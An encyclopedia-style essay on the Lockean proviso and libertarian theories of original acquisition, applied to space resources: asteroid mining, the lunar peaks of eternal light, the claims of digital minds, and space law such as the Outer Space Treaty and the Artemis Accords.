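# The Lockean proviso and claims to unowned resources in space

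## How unowned things come to be owned

The Lockean proviso requires anyone who takes an unowned thing to leave "enough, and as good" for others. The English philosopher John Locke used that phrase in the *Second Treatise* (1689), where he tried to explain how private property could begin. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, coined the name "Lockean proviso" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and political philosophers have argued ever since over how much a taker must leave, and for whom.

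Original acquisition, or appropriation, means coming to own a thing that nobody owned before. People usually get property by buying it, inheriting it or receiving it as a gift, and the new owner's title is only as good as the old owner's. But the chain of transfers behind any field or gold ring has to begin with somebody who took the land or metal when nobody owned it, and a theory of property has to explain what gave that person a right to it.

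Most of those first takings on Earth have already happened, but nearly all of those in space are still to come, and the quantities of resources are enormous. Space also raises the question, which Locke had no reason to ask, of whether the "others" in his proviso might include minds that run on computers.

### Locke's argument

Locke grants at the outset (section 25) that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so nobody begins with more right to a given oak than anybody else. He must then explain how one person can come to own an acorn. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century writers on natural law, had argued that people agreed to private property, openly or tacitly. Locke wants an explanation that needs no express agreement among all the "commoners".

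Locke argues that if people have the earth for their use, there must be some way for an individual to make a part of it his or her own, since food does nobody any good until one particular person eats it (section 26). Every person has a property in his or her own person, to which nobody else has any right, and therefore also in the labour of that person's body and hands (section 27). Someone who takes a thing out of the state in which nature left it mixes this labour with it. Because others have no right to the labour now joined to the thing, they lose their right to the thing itself. In the same sentence, Locke adds the condition that this holds "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others".

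Locke thinks very little labour is needed to make an unowned thing one's own. In section 28, he asks whether the acorns that a hungry man gathers under an oak become his when he digests them, eats them, boils them, carries them home, or picks them up. He answers that if picking them up did not make them his, nothing later could. Filling a pitcher at a fountain likewise makes the water one's own. The labour can also be someone else's, since a master owns the turf that his servant has cut, just as a digger owns the ore he has dug. Whether a person can own things through labour that is not his own matters more once machines do the digging.

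Locke argues that people can take things from the commons without everyone else's consent, because anyone who had to wait for it would starve in the midst of plenty. Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century English writer on natural law, pointed out that a man can eat acorns from a common stock under the right of use that everyone has, without owning them first. The danger of starvation therefore supports only a right to use things without asking, and the right to own them has to come from the labour.

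The claim that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them is the weakest part of Locke's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* lists the well-known objections. Labour is an activity, so it can't literally be mixed with a field. Nozick observed that if he poured a can of his own tomato juice into an unowned ocean, he would lose the juice without gaining the ocean. And if mixing were enough, it is hard to see why working on another person's property would not make the worker a part-owner of it. Many later defenders of private property therefore argue instead that ownership lets people plan around things they can count on and prevents the overuse that ruins a resource open to all.

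Locke's condition that enough and as good be left for others has held up better. In section 33, he argues that someone who takes a long drink from a river does no injury to the next person, who still has a whole river of the same water. Likewise, a man who encloses land where plenty remains has in effect taken nothing, so nobody has a complaint and he needs nobody's consent. The reasoning fails where land is scarce. In section 35, Locke says that if someone enclosed part of the common land in a populous country like England, the remainder would not be as good to the other commoners as the whole had been.

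In section 37, Locke also defends enclosure on the ground that cultivated land is more productive. He says that an acre of it yields ten times as much as an acre left wild, and he thinks the true figure is nearer a hundred. A farmer who lives better off ten enclosed acres than off a hundred wild ones has therefore, he argues, given ninety acres to mankind. In his river example, the second drinker still has water, but enclosure may leave the farmer's neighbours with less land and more food. Later readers of the proviso disagree over whether the extra food can make up for the lost land.

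Locke separately forbids waste. People may take as much as they can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that belongs to others (section 31). Someone who gathers a cartload of plums in a country full of plum trees and lets half of them rot has left enough and as good for everybody, but in Locke's view has still invaded his neighbour's share. Someone who drains the only spring in a desert and drinks all the water leaves none for others, even though he wastes nothing. The ban on waste also covers land. If the grass rots inside a man's fence, or his fruit perishes ungathered, anyone else may take the plot (section 38).

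Locke's rule against letting things spoil does not limit how much someone may own of goods that last. A man may swap plums that would rot in a week for nuts that last a year, or for a piece of metal, and he may accumulate the metal without limit (section 46). Locke argues that by agreeing to use gold and silver as money, people tacitly agreed to very unequal holdings (section 50). The iron in an asteroid lasts far longer than nuts, so the rule would hardly limit the hoarding of asteroids. It is harder to apply to a star, whose light streams away whether or not anyone collects it.

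The distinction also affects how much one can read into "enough, and as good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Locke speaks of people's shares in only three sections, each time while discussing spoilage. That counts against the view that Locke meant the proviso itself to promise equal shares.

### Nozick and the two libertarianisms

Nozick made the proviso part of his entitlement theory, a general account of who may justly hold what. The theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition, which includes the proviso, governs how people first come to own unowned things. The principle of transfer governs sales, gifts and other voluntary transfers. The principle of rectification governs how to deal with holdings gained by violating the other two, for instance by theft or fraud. In a world without injustice, people would be entitled only to what they had acquired or received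 in accordance with the first two principles. The resulting distribution would be just, however unequal, because on this theory the justice of a holding depends on its history and not on its size. In space, almost all questions of ownership currently concern acquisition, since there is almost nothing there yet to transfer or steal.

Libertarians such as Nozick place great weight on self-ownership, a person's full right to control their own body, mind and labour. In *Left-Libertarianism*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2012) compares it to owning a car. The owner decides who may use the car, can sell it or give it away, and has a claim to compensation from anyone who uses it without permission. Self-ownership does not settle who may own things outside one's own body, and libertarians disagree about natural resources, which Vallentyne defines as things that have no moral standing and that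 no agent other than God has transformed. This definition covers an untouched asteroid but not an ingot made from it.

Right-libertarianism combines self-ownership with a weak limit, or none, on taking natural resources. Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson take the most permissive position, that whoever first claims a thing may keep or destroy it and owes others nothing. Nozick imposes a weak proviso, that others must not end up worse off than they would have been if nobody had taken the thing. Supporters of such a weak limit think that private ownership does people a great deal of good, and that barriers to acquisition put this good at risk.

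Left-libertarianism holds that people own themselves and that everyone has an egalitarian claim to the value of natural resources. In most versions, people may take unowned resources without asking, but those who take more than their share owe payment to those who have less. Vallentyne argues that because no human being made the land or the minerals, the luck of claiming them first is a weak basis for owning everything they yield. Left-libertarians disagree about what an equal share would be. Locke does not fit neatly into either left- or right-libertarianism, because he forbade waste, denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, and recognised a duty to provide subsistence for those who could not provide their own.

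### Unowned, common and joint

Whether someone needs permission to take a thing depends on whether and how it is already owned. If it is unowned, nobody has a right to keep others away from it, so a taker needs no permission. If people own it in common, each of them has a right to use it and none may simply shut the others out. Locke thought of the early world in this way, and he held that any commoner could turn parts of it into private property by labour. If people own a thing jointly, they hold it as a group, much as partners hold a firm, and one of them may take a part only with the consent of the rest. Locke described the common land of an English parish as its "joint property" and wrote that nobody could fence off a piece without the agreement of the other commoners, because the law had made it common.

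People may help themselves to a resource whether it is unowned or commonly owned, but the distinction affects why a taker should leave anything for others. Co-owners lose something of theirs when one of them takes a part, so a proviso follows naturally from their rights. If nobody owned the thing, the others lose only a chance to use it, so requiring the taker to leave something for them needs a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses this point against Nozick: people may usually exercise their rights without first making sure that nobody ends up worse off, so why should the right to appropriate be different?

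Joint ownership of everything, in its strictest form, would give each person a veto over everyone else's use of resources. Vallentyne calls this version crazy. Every action uses some land or air, so nobody could rightfully do anything without the consent of all the others. A milder version requires consent only for ownership, not for use, but then a person who has gathered a pile of apples has no grounds for complaint if a passer-by takes them. Vallentyne prefers to let people take resources without consent and to protect others by requiring compensation for any excess.

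### Digital minds

Locke wrote about human beings. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that run on computer hardware, particularly those with experiences, desires and a capacity to reason and decide for themselves. They assume that a machine with the right design could be conscious, and note that on some accounts it could have moral status even if it were not. Such a mind would matter for its own sake. It might also own itself, since Vallentyne ascribes self-ownership to agents, a term that is not obviously limited to humans.

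Some digital minds might be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from a unit of resources than humans do. Nozick imagined such a being, which he called a utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster in order to maximize total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could one day build such beings, and they describe nine routes to doing so. Several of these routes don't require an unusual psychology. To adapt their example, suppose the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware is also much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. And because software is easy to copy, there could soon be a great many such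 minds, each with its own claim.

A simple utilitarian view implies that humans should hand over everything to super-beneficiaries. Most people reject that, and the natural reply is that humans have rights. Nobody may seize a person's house merely because somebody else would get more out of it. Shulman and Bostrom answer that even if nobody violates any rights, super-beneficiaries "could have stronger moral claims to state aid or natural resources", and the stronger those claims are, the less humans may defensibly claim for themselves. Existing property rights don't secure the stars for humans, because nobody owns the stars yet.

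How far this argument applies depends on one's theory of acquisition. For Rothbard, the strength of a claim does not matter, because the first taker owes others nothing, whatever they need. Under a proviso, it can matter a great deal, because the taker must leave enough for others, and someone has to decide who those others are and how much is enough for them.

Shulman and Bostrom think the conflict need not be ruinous. They compare giving everything to either side with a split in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By the utilitarian standard, the split is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, they suggest, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because total resources would be so large.

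### How much there is to take

Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how large that total could be. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. No spacecraft can outrun light, so the accessible universe, the part that spacecraft sent from here could reach, is at most this large. By his estimate, the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A share of 0.01 per cent would be two million galaxies.

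These 20 billion are less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary in the same place, at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies visible in the Hubble Deep Field, the space telescope's long exposure of a small patch of sky, are already beyond that boundary, so people will never reach them.

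Ord calculated a rough figure of 17.5 billion galaxies from an estimate of their average density, then rounded it to reflect the uncertainty. The speed of the craft matters much more than this uncertainty. Craft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far and so reach a thousandth of the volume, or some 20 million galaxies. Much of the matter may also be useless, since dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of it. The boundary rests on the standard cosmological model, and if the expansion does not keep accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies might have no limit. Ord's totals also leave aside other civilisations, which may already own the galaxies they inhabit.

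About three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, but waiting 50 million years would lose only 1 per cent of the reachable volume, so the fear of waste gives little reason to claim galaxies quickly. Any rule that requires everyone's consent would fail over large enough distances. By Ord's figures, a settler who had travelled more than 8.2 billion light years, half-way to the edge of the reachable universe, could never get a message back to Earth to ask for consent.

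Someone who drinks from Locke's river leaves enough for others. Whether the same is true of someone who claims some of the 10²¹ available stars depends on how many others want a share. A digital population could keep doubling for as long as it found hardware to run on. If it began with a single mind, 77 doublings would give it more members than the accessible universe has stars, even on the highest estimate.

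## A company mines an asteroid

A company may take water or metal from an asteroid that passes near Earth. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* names AstroForge among the firms developing the technology. Estimates of what such firms could earn vary widely. *Space Mining in Practice*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), repeats a figure of 1.5 trillion dollars in profit from the ten most cost-effective asteroids. *Asteroid Resource Utilization* (Rivkin, Milazzo et al., 2020) reports that more sober analysts expect perhaps a few tens of billions over the next few decades, at the low end.

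Suppose a company sends a robotic craft to an asteroid the size of Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide and has already been sampled by a NASA spacecraft. Engineers on Earth direct the work. The craft sinks a shaft, heats the rock to drive out its water and fills its tanks with a thousand tonnes of it. Bennu's mass is about 73 million tonnes, so the company has taken about one part in 73,000 of the asteroid. It might now own the water in the tanks, the shaft and the ground around it, the whole asteroid, or nothing. Other asteroids are plentiful, so for the moment nobody can complain of having too little left.

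### What labour attaches to

Locke explained why labour should give a title, but his metaphor of mixing doesn't show how far the title extends. Nozick asks whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars has mixed his labour with that plot, the whole planet, or the whole uninhabited universe. He considers whether the title covers the smallest area in which the act lowers entropy (roughly, disorder), but nobody could use that test to draw a boundary. He adds that someone who fences a territory would presumably own only the fence and the ground directly beneath it.

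Nozick imagined someone spilling tomato juice into the sea, with the juice made radioactive so that its owner could check that the molecules had spread evenly throughout. Even such thorough mixing gains the owner nothing. On the asteroid, the company's gas would similarly spread from the lander's thrusters and settle on rock that the company never otherwise touches. If mixing were what mattered, this exhaust would strengthen the company's claim more than drilling would.

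The best reply comes from A. John Simmons's *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), which reads Locke's labour as purposeful activity that brings a thing into somebody's plans and puts it to use, rather than as something literally mixed into it. Drilling an asteroid for water uses the asteroid, but spraying exhaust over it does not, just as pouring juice into the sea does not use the sea. This reading also roughly limits the company's title to what its project uses, which is the water and, while the work lasts, the shaft and the landing site. But a company could announce a plan to mine the entire asteroid over the next three centuries. Simmons's reading gives a sensible answer only if the plan counts just to the extent that the company has carried it out, and then most of the asteroid stays unowned.

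Nozick also considers the idea that labour gives a title because it adds value. He then asks why the labourer should get the whole object rather than only the value added. This hardly matters for the water. Nobody would pay for water locked in the rock of a distant asteroid, so nearly all the value of a delivered tonne comes from finding, extracting and moving it. The question matters more for the ground, because Locke let a man own as much land as he tills, plants and improves (section 32), and a miner leaves a hole rather than an improved field. If improvement earns a title, the company has a much better claim to the water it removes than to the ground it mines.

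### Water, shaft, asteroid

Jim Bridenstine, then the head of NASA, compared mining in space to fishing in international waters, where nobody owns the ocean but "you own the tuna". Rivkin and colleagues, who report the remark, object that anyone with a net or a fishing pole can start fishing, while asteroid mining requires advanced technology and a lot of capital. They think the first companies to succeed may well be the only ones. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* adds that fish breed and minerals don't. Both differences affect how much a company must leave for others, but neither is a reason to think a rival may take water the company has already collected.

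Rutherforth's point about acorns also applies to rocket fuel. A crew that uses up the water by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen and burning them needs only a right to use it without asking, which is weaker than ownership. A company that wants to sell the water needs full title, because a buyer will want the power to keep everyone else away from it, including the seller.

The company needs others to stay out of the shaft while it works, because a second drill in the same hole could wreck both drills. A right against interference would protect the company, and that right could lapse when its craft leaves. Permanent ownership of the ground would need a justification other than safety. If the company has left machinery behind and means to return in ten years, it still has a project there and would have some complaint against a rival who moved in. It is hard to say what complaint it would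 have if it had left with no plan to return.

The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, argues on efficiency grounds for owning entire asteroids. Ownership gives people a reason to produce and maintain things, and it tends to move scarce things to whoever values them most, but enforcing it takes resources. Some of the usual reasons for turning a thing into property don't apply to asteroids, because they already exist and people are unlikely to run out of them "any century soon". But an asteroid that people have hollowed out to live in gets most of its value from their effort, and Friedman would treat it as theirs. He adds that knowing which minerals an untouched asteroid contains is valuable, so to encourage exploration it might make sense to give the asteroid to whoever has landed on it, much as mining law on Earth lets a prospector stake a claim.

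Friedman also gives the main objection to this rule, which is that when land goes to the first claimant, people spend resources on being first. Some economists argue that American settlers under the Homestead Act moved onto land before it was worth farming, and that this wasted a large part of the land's value. A rule that granted an asteroid to whoever landed on it first could start a similar race, with probes landing on one asteroid after another and mining none of them. Any argument of this kind also gives people only a reason to adopt a rule, so a company that lands before anyone has adopted the rule can't use it to claim title.

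On an asteroid only ten metres across, the mining site is the whole asteroid, so granting a company title to the ground it uses means granting it the entire body. Granting title only to what the company removes may have the same result, because the company may haul the whole asteroid away.

### Owners who owe nothing to others

Now suppose the company claims the whole of the larger asteroid, and this does leave somebody worse off. Some libertarians hold that this person has still suffered no injustice.

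Rothbard holds that owners owe others nothing, but he is rather strict about how people become owners. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he imagines Robinson Crusoe landing on an empty continent and declaring all of it his. Rothbard says Crusoe owns only the land he has put to use. In an article on air pollution from the same year, he says that a first user acquires the "technological unit" of a resource, meaning as much as the use requires. A radio station, for instance, acquires enough of the spectrum to broadcast without interference. Under this rule, the mining company would own its water and its working site, and it would own the whole asteroid only if the operation needed all of it. Once the company owns them, it may leave them idle forever. Rothbard rejects the Lockean proviso because every taking of land leaves less for others to take, so the proviso might forbid private land altogether.

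Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, argues in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988) from a general right to liberty, under which people may do what they like as long as they don't interfere with what others are doing. The first user of a thing interrupts nobody, but a newcomer who takes it over interrupts the first user. A newcomer who is kept from using it loses nothing, in Narveson's view, because they never had it.

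Edward Feser takes the most radical position, in *There Is No Such Thing as an Unjust Initial Acquisition* (2005). He argues that taking a resource is unjust only if it wrongs someone who already had a right to it, and nobody has a right to an unowned resource. He concludes that first acquisitions are neither just nor unjust, and that justice becomes relevant only afterwards, when owners transfer or use what they hold. If he is right, acquisition needs no proviso. Feser later gave up libertarianism for a natural-law theory on which property rights have limits and governments may tax.

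The trouble with Feser's argument is the step from "nobody had a right to it" to "nobody can be wronged". Suppose a research team lands on the far side of the asteroid before the company claims all of it. Before the claim, the team's members could walk about freely, but now they are trespassers who must leave or pay rent. The company has imposed this duty on them unilaterally, and they may reasonably ask what gives it that power. They can object to losing their freedom even though they never owned the asteroid.

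Defenders of unilateral acquisition reply that people acquire duties without their consent all the time. When a child is born, everybody on Earth comes under a duty not to harm it. If that is acceptable, a taking can't be wrong merely because it creates duties. I think this comparison supports the company's claim to the water more than its claim to the asteroid. The duty to leave a full tank alone is light and protects something people have worked for, while the duty to keep off 73 million tonnes of rock, nearly all of it untouched, protects very little work.

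### Whether one party can make a title alone

Immanuel Kant turned the worry about imposed duties into a theory of property in *The Doctrine of Right* (1797). He argues that one person's will cannot bind everyone else, because all are equally free. Only a will that unites everyone could do that, and it exists only where people live under common laws. Until they do, a person may take things and resist those who try to seize them, but the holding is provisional. It becomes conclusive when the holder and the others enter a civil condition, in which a public authority settles disputes. Kant thinks people who can't avoid one another have a duty to enter one.

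Kant treats working the land as merely one sign that somebody has taken possession of it, and he notes that signs requiring less effort would do. He says a first taker's claim extends as far as the taker can defend it. Friedman describes how that could look on an asteroid, where an established mining settlement could dig into the rock, hide behind it or throw it at a trespasser. Such a settlement could defend a claim to the entire asteroid, while a company with only a robotic drill there could defend almost none of it. This rule favours the strong, which is one reason to want the civil condition.

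Kant would also dispute that a company can own the water without owning the ground. He argues that people must acquire land first, because someone with no right to the place where his goods lie can't object if others push the goods aside to stand there. By this reasoning, a company that left a stockpile of ice on an asteroid it didn't own couldn't object if others moved the ice to use the site.

Kant argues that all landholders form a community because the Earth is a sphere, so people can't scatter forever and must eventually deal with one another. On an endless plane, he says, they might never form a community. Space is more like that plane, but Kant's argument still applies to near-Earth asteroids because the miners leave from the same planet, go after the same convenient targets and sell to the same customers.

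The best reply to Kant is that his standard is too high to count against the company in particular. He says that acquisition stays provisional until the contract behind it includes the whole human race. No state has ever met that condition, so the title to a farm in Bavaria is provisional too. The company can argue that if provisional title is good enough for the farm, it is good enough for a tank of water. A Kantian can answer that the farmer has neighbours, courts and a land register, and that the company should help build their equivalents before it claims more than its water.

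Those who think that humanity jointly owns space would require the company to get permission for the water as well. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, doubts that humanity has such a claim. He finds it hard to see how humans could defend exclusive ownership of the Moon against another party with vital interests of its own, if one existed. The Moon's closeness and its daily effects on human life might justify a demand that nobody interfere with it, but they don't make it human property. Milligan recognises that the claim of joint ownership is also meant to prevent any single person, firm or group of states from owning part of the Moon. This purpose is the claim's best defence, but it is also a reason to think the claim is unnecessary, since a rule against exclusive claims would prevent the same thing even if nobody owned the Moon.

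Milligan also doubts that planting a flag, arriving first or mixing labour with lunar soil is enough by itself to make anything private property. Such acts may help settle who owns what once an institution of property exists, but they can't justify having the institution. A Lockean will reply that theft still seems wrong where no such institution exists. If two strangers meet at the asteroid and one drains the other's tank, the victim has a grievance that doesn't depend on any legislature. Milligan could accept the grievance and still deny that it proves ownership, because wronging someone by taking what they are using differs from violating a right to sell it, bequeath it or keep it for ever.

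Milligan does examine another route to property in space, which he calls the argument from duty. According to this argument, humans have a duty to ensure that humanity survives, which in the end requires settling elsewhere, and the chance to begin may not last. Private investors could do much of the work, but they want property rights, so governments should recognise such rights, at first over asteroids and eventually over land on moons and planets. He suspects that licences to extract would not be a sufficient incentive, because the investment is huge and speculative, the payoff is distant, and investors like the security of a title they can transfer. Even a semblance of ownership might satisfy them.

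Milligan accepts the duty but denies that it overrides everything else. Settling other worlds would probably require nuclear technology, genetic modification and experiments on animals, so it could conflict with a duty to live more justly and with more care for the environment on Earth. He concludes that there are some reasons to recognise property in asteroids, but that other considerations may override them. On this view, the company would own its asteroid because, and to the extent that, a policy of recognising such property is worthwhile. A government could change or withdraw that policy without taking anything the company owned by natural right.

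### What the law allows

International law has already rejected one possible answer. More than 110 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I lets all states explore and use space, calls for them to do so in the interests of all countries, and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bans "national appropriation" of any part of space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Some advocates of private property point out that Article II mentions only nations. The Space Review answers that under Article VI a company needs its government's authorisation and supervision, and its activities count as national ones. A private claim to an asteroid would need the state's backing, and by backing it the state would appropriate the asteroid.

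Governments disagree about whether the company can own the water it extracts. The United States holds that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty protects resources only while they are in place, so anyone who extracts them can own and sell them. In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency called attempts to privatise the Moon illegal, and in 2021 Indonesia told the UN that mining must respect the common heritage of mankind. The treaty does not clearly favour either side, since it mentions neither mining nor extracted resources. Under it, space most resembles Locke's original commons, which everyone may use, but the treaty has no provision for enclosing part of it, as Locke's farmer encloses a field.

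The American reading is harder to defend for small asteroids. The Space Review notes that a company working on one may in practice shut out everybody else, which looks like ownership of the whole body. One proposed definition would avoid the problem by limiting "celestial bodies" to natural objects that people can't move from their orbits. Article II would then not apply to a boulder that a company can tow. Cheney (2020), in *Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Property in Outer Space*, warns against exempting bodies because of their size. The exemption would also extend to larger asteroids as better engines made them movable.

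The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the Outer Space Treaty, and it also covers the other bodies of the solar system. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, organisation or person may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". The parties undertake to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. It must share the benefits equitably, with special regard for developing countries and for those who contributed to the work. No other treaty comes closer to joint ownership, although one can argue from the words "in place" that extracted resources can become property. Only seventeen states remained parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

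The United States passed its own law in 2015. It entitles American citizens to possess, own, transport, use and sell the space resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations, and it disclaims any ownership of a celestial body. The law follows Locke's rule that people own what they gather, such as acorns, but not his rule that they can also own the land they cultivate. It doesn't require them to leave enough for others, so within its narrow scope it resembles Rothbard's position more than Locke's. The Space Review calls this approach an end-run around the treaty because it presents mining as the gathering of loose goods, while many legal systems treat mining as an interest in land. Louisiana's mineral code, for instance, would treat the same right as an interest in the land itself.

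Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The commentary on Luxembourg's draft law relied on an old rule of French and Belgian law under which a person comes to own an unowned thing by physically removing it. It cited François Laurent, a nineteenth-century jurist, who held that nobody could appropriate the high seas but that anyone could appropriate the fish and shellfish in them. Under this theory of first possession, ownership does not depend on how hard the taker worked. All three countries also require a company to get official permission first. This makes their laws similar to the licensed extraction that Milligan considered, in which ownership depends largely on the state's rules rather than on labour, as it did for Locke.

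NASA has tried to establish practice that supports the American reading. In 2020 it signed contracts with four companies to buy small amounts of lunar soil, which the companies would collect and hand over on the Moon. Japan authorised one of them, ispace, to make such a sale, but the company's lander crashed in April 2023. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* treats the Act of 2015 as notable less for its content than as a sign of a change in who makes space law and how.

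The United States has spread the same reading to other governments through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles it launched in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords also provide for temporary safety zones around an operation, where others should coordinate with the operator. This gives a company something like the limited right to a working site described above. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), the Accords apply only to governments and only to their civil activities. Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026. For a Kantian, the growing number of signatories matters to some extent, but an agreement among willing states still can't bind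 the others.

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is the closest thing to a forum for everyone. Its legal subcommittee created a working group on space resources in 2021. The group's first draft of principles was the United Nations' *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025). By October 2025 the group was considering an extra principle that repeated the Accords' phrase about extraction almost word for word. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the extra principle among the proposals on which states had not yet reached a common understanding.

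In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, told the committee's legal subcommittee that the group would hold up to six more meetings and seek consensus by 2027, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. The group published a consolidated draft in September. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, finds that the draft selects, combines or removes many of the earlier alternatives, though states may still change it. The principles will not be binding, and at least one delegation told the April session that the existing legal framework works and that states need no further binding agreements, according to another transcript in *Outer Space*. States also disagree over terms. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries", which China and several others want to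 keep, and that no substitute won consensus.

If the group succeeds, the company will know better what governments expect of it, but not whether it has wronged anyone. For a Lockean, a statute can recognise or violate a title but can't create one. A Kantian gives law a larger role, but only law made on behalf of everyone could make the title conclusive, and no such law exists. States can also change their legal position without changing any of the moral facts. Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state withdraw on a year's notice. The treaty would then no longer stop it from claiming the whole asteroid, but the research team on the far side would have the same complaint as before.

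## One operator occupies the sunlit peaks of the Moon

The sun almost never sets on a few ridges and crater rims near the Moon's poles. Whoever occupies them leaves others nothing similar, whereas a company that takes water from one asteroid leaves plenty of asteroids for others. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) argued that these sites could cause a dispute over lunar property within years rather than decades.

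The peaks stay lit because the Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, compared with Earth's 23.5. At the poles the sun stays close to the horizon all year, and high ground catches it nearly all the time. Equipment there has almost constant solar power and needs fewer of the heavy batteries used to get through the two-week lunar night. Some nearby craters never get any sunlight, and water ice may survive in them. Elvis and colleagues compare this nearness of power and ice to that of iron and coal in England, which helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. The sunlit peaks are much scarcer than the dark craters, which cover thousands of square kilometres.

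Elvis and colleagues put the total area of the peaks at about one square kilometre, or one part in 38 million of the Moon's surface, though a fraction they give elsewhere works out at only 380 square metres. Some ground at the north pole appears to be in permanent sunlight. The south pole, which interests explorers more, has none. The areas there that get sunlight more than 70 per cent of the time measure a few hundred square metres each. But ten metres above the ground, a region of 200 by 500 metres gets sunlight more than 90 per cent of the time.

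### A wire along a ridge

*The Peaks of Eternal Light* gives the example of a radio telescope that is little more than a bare wire, at least 100 metres long, strung on posts along one of the southern ridges. It would observe the sun at wavelengths longer than 10 metres, which Earth's atmosphere blocks. A long, thin ridge suits the wire and would give astronomers an almost unbroken view of the sun, which makes it much easier to analyse how the signal varies. Everybody else would have to stay away for the telescope to work, because nearby electrical equipment would interfere with the signal and a passing rover could knock over the posts, which would stand loosely in the lunar soil.

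Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out a claim to own the ridge. Article XII opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from other states, but requires them to give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations. Since any visit would interfere with this telescope, the state that laid the wire could ask others to respect their duty not to interfere, without ever claiming the ridge. Elvis and colleagues call the result "quasi-property". The occupier could trade its position for concessions elsewhere on the Moon, even if it had never had much interest in studying the sun. Other states could request consultations under Article IX, but the treaty gives them no way to settle the dispute.

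This reading puts the visitors' duty of care above their right of access, but the treaty doesn't rank the two. Someone who thinks the law always contains one right answer could deny that there is any gap to exploit. Elvis and colleagues doubt this view of law because lawyers spend so much time looking for loopholes.

Their argument needs no theory of how people come to own things, but a Lockean still has to decide what someone acquires by placing the wire. Nozick's remark about fences suggests that the owner gets only the ground under the posts. Rothbard's rule is much more generous, because it gives a first user as much of a resource as the use requires, and a sensitive antenna requires a wide belt of radio silence. The owner of a cheap, easily disturbed instrument could therefore acquire more of the Moon than the owner of a sturdy, expensive one, which is a good reason to ask what an owner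 must leave for others.

### Leaving others as much as before

Suppose the operator wants power rather than data, and puts up masts with solar panels on every usable ridge near the south pole. A mining crew then arrives to extract ice from a dark crater nearby.

On the strict reading, the proviso required the operator to leave others able to take as much as they could have taken before. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Locke meant something like this. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (Cohen 1986) distinguishes this reading from a rule that takers leave each other person a share as good as their own. Locke's man who drinks from a river passes the strict test, because nobody could be better off if he had left the water there. The operator on the ridges clearly fails it, and even an operator that took a single strip would fail once other people had uses for all the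 rest.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, rejects the strict reading because he thinks it would forbid all private ownership, including the first taking, made when there was plenty left. Suppose that the pole has five usable strips and that five operators take one each. A sixth operator arrives and finds none left. The fifth operator's taking made the sixth worse off, so it violated the proviso. But if nobody may take the fifth strip, then the fourth operator took the last strip that anyone was allowed to take. That made the fifth operator worse off, so the fourth taking violated the proviso too. The same reasoning, which Nozick describes as trying to "zip back from Z to A", disqualifies the third operator, the second and finally the first.

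Nozick avoids this result by distinguishing two ways in which a taking can make somebody worse off. The person may lose the chance to appropriate something, or the freedom to use something open to everyone. The strict reading counts both losses, but Nozick counts only the second. The fourth operator left the fifth free to use the last strip alongside everybody else, so the argument no longer rules out every taking back to the first.

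Cohen points out in a footnote that Nozick has misidentified what stops the regress. Nozick's strict proviso lets a taker compensate people for the chances they lose. If the fifth operator can pay the sixth, the fifth taking is permissible and the regress never starts. Nozick's weaker proviso, as he first states it, has no compensation clause. It would forbid people to enclose all the common land in a country if some of them ended up with none, and Nozick wants to defend societies where this has happened. Cohen concludes that Nozick needs the compensation clause, and Nozick's final version includes one.

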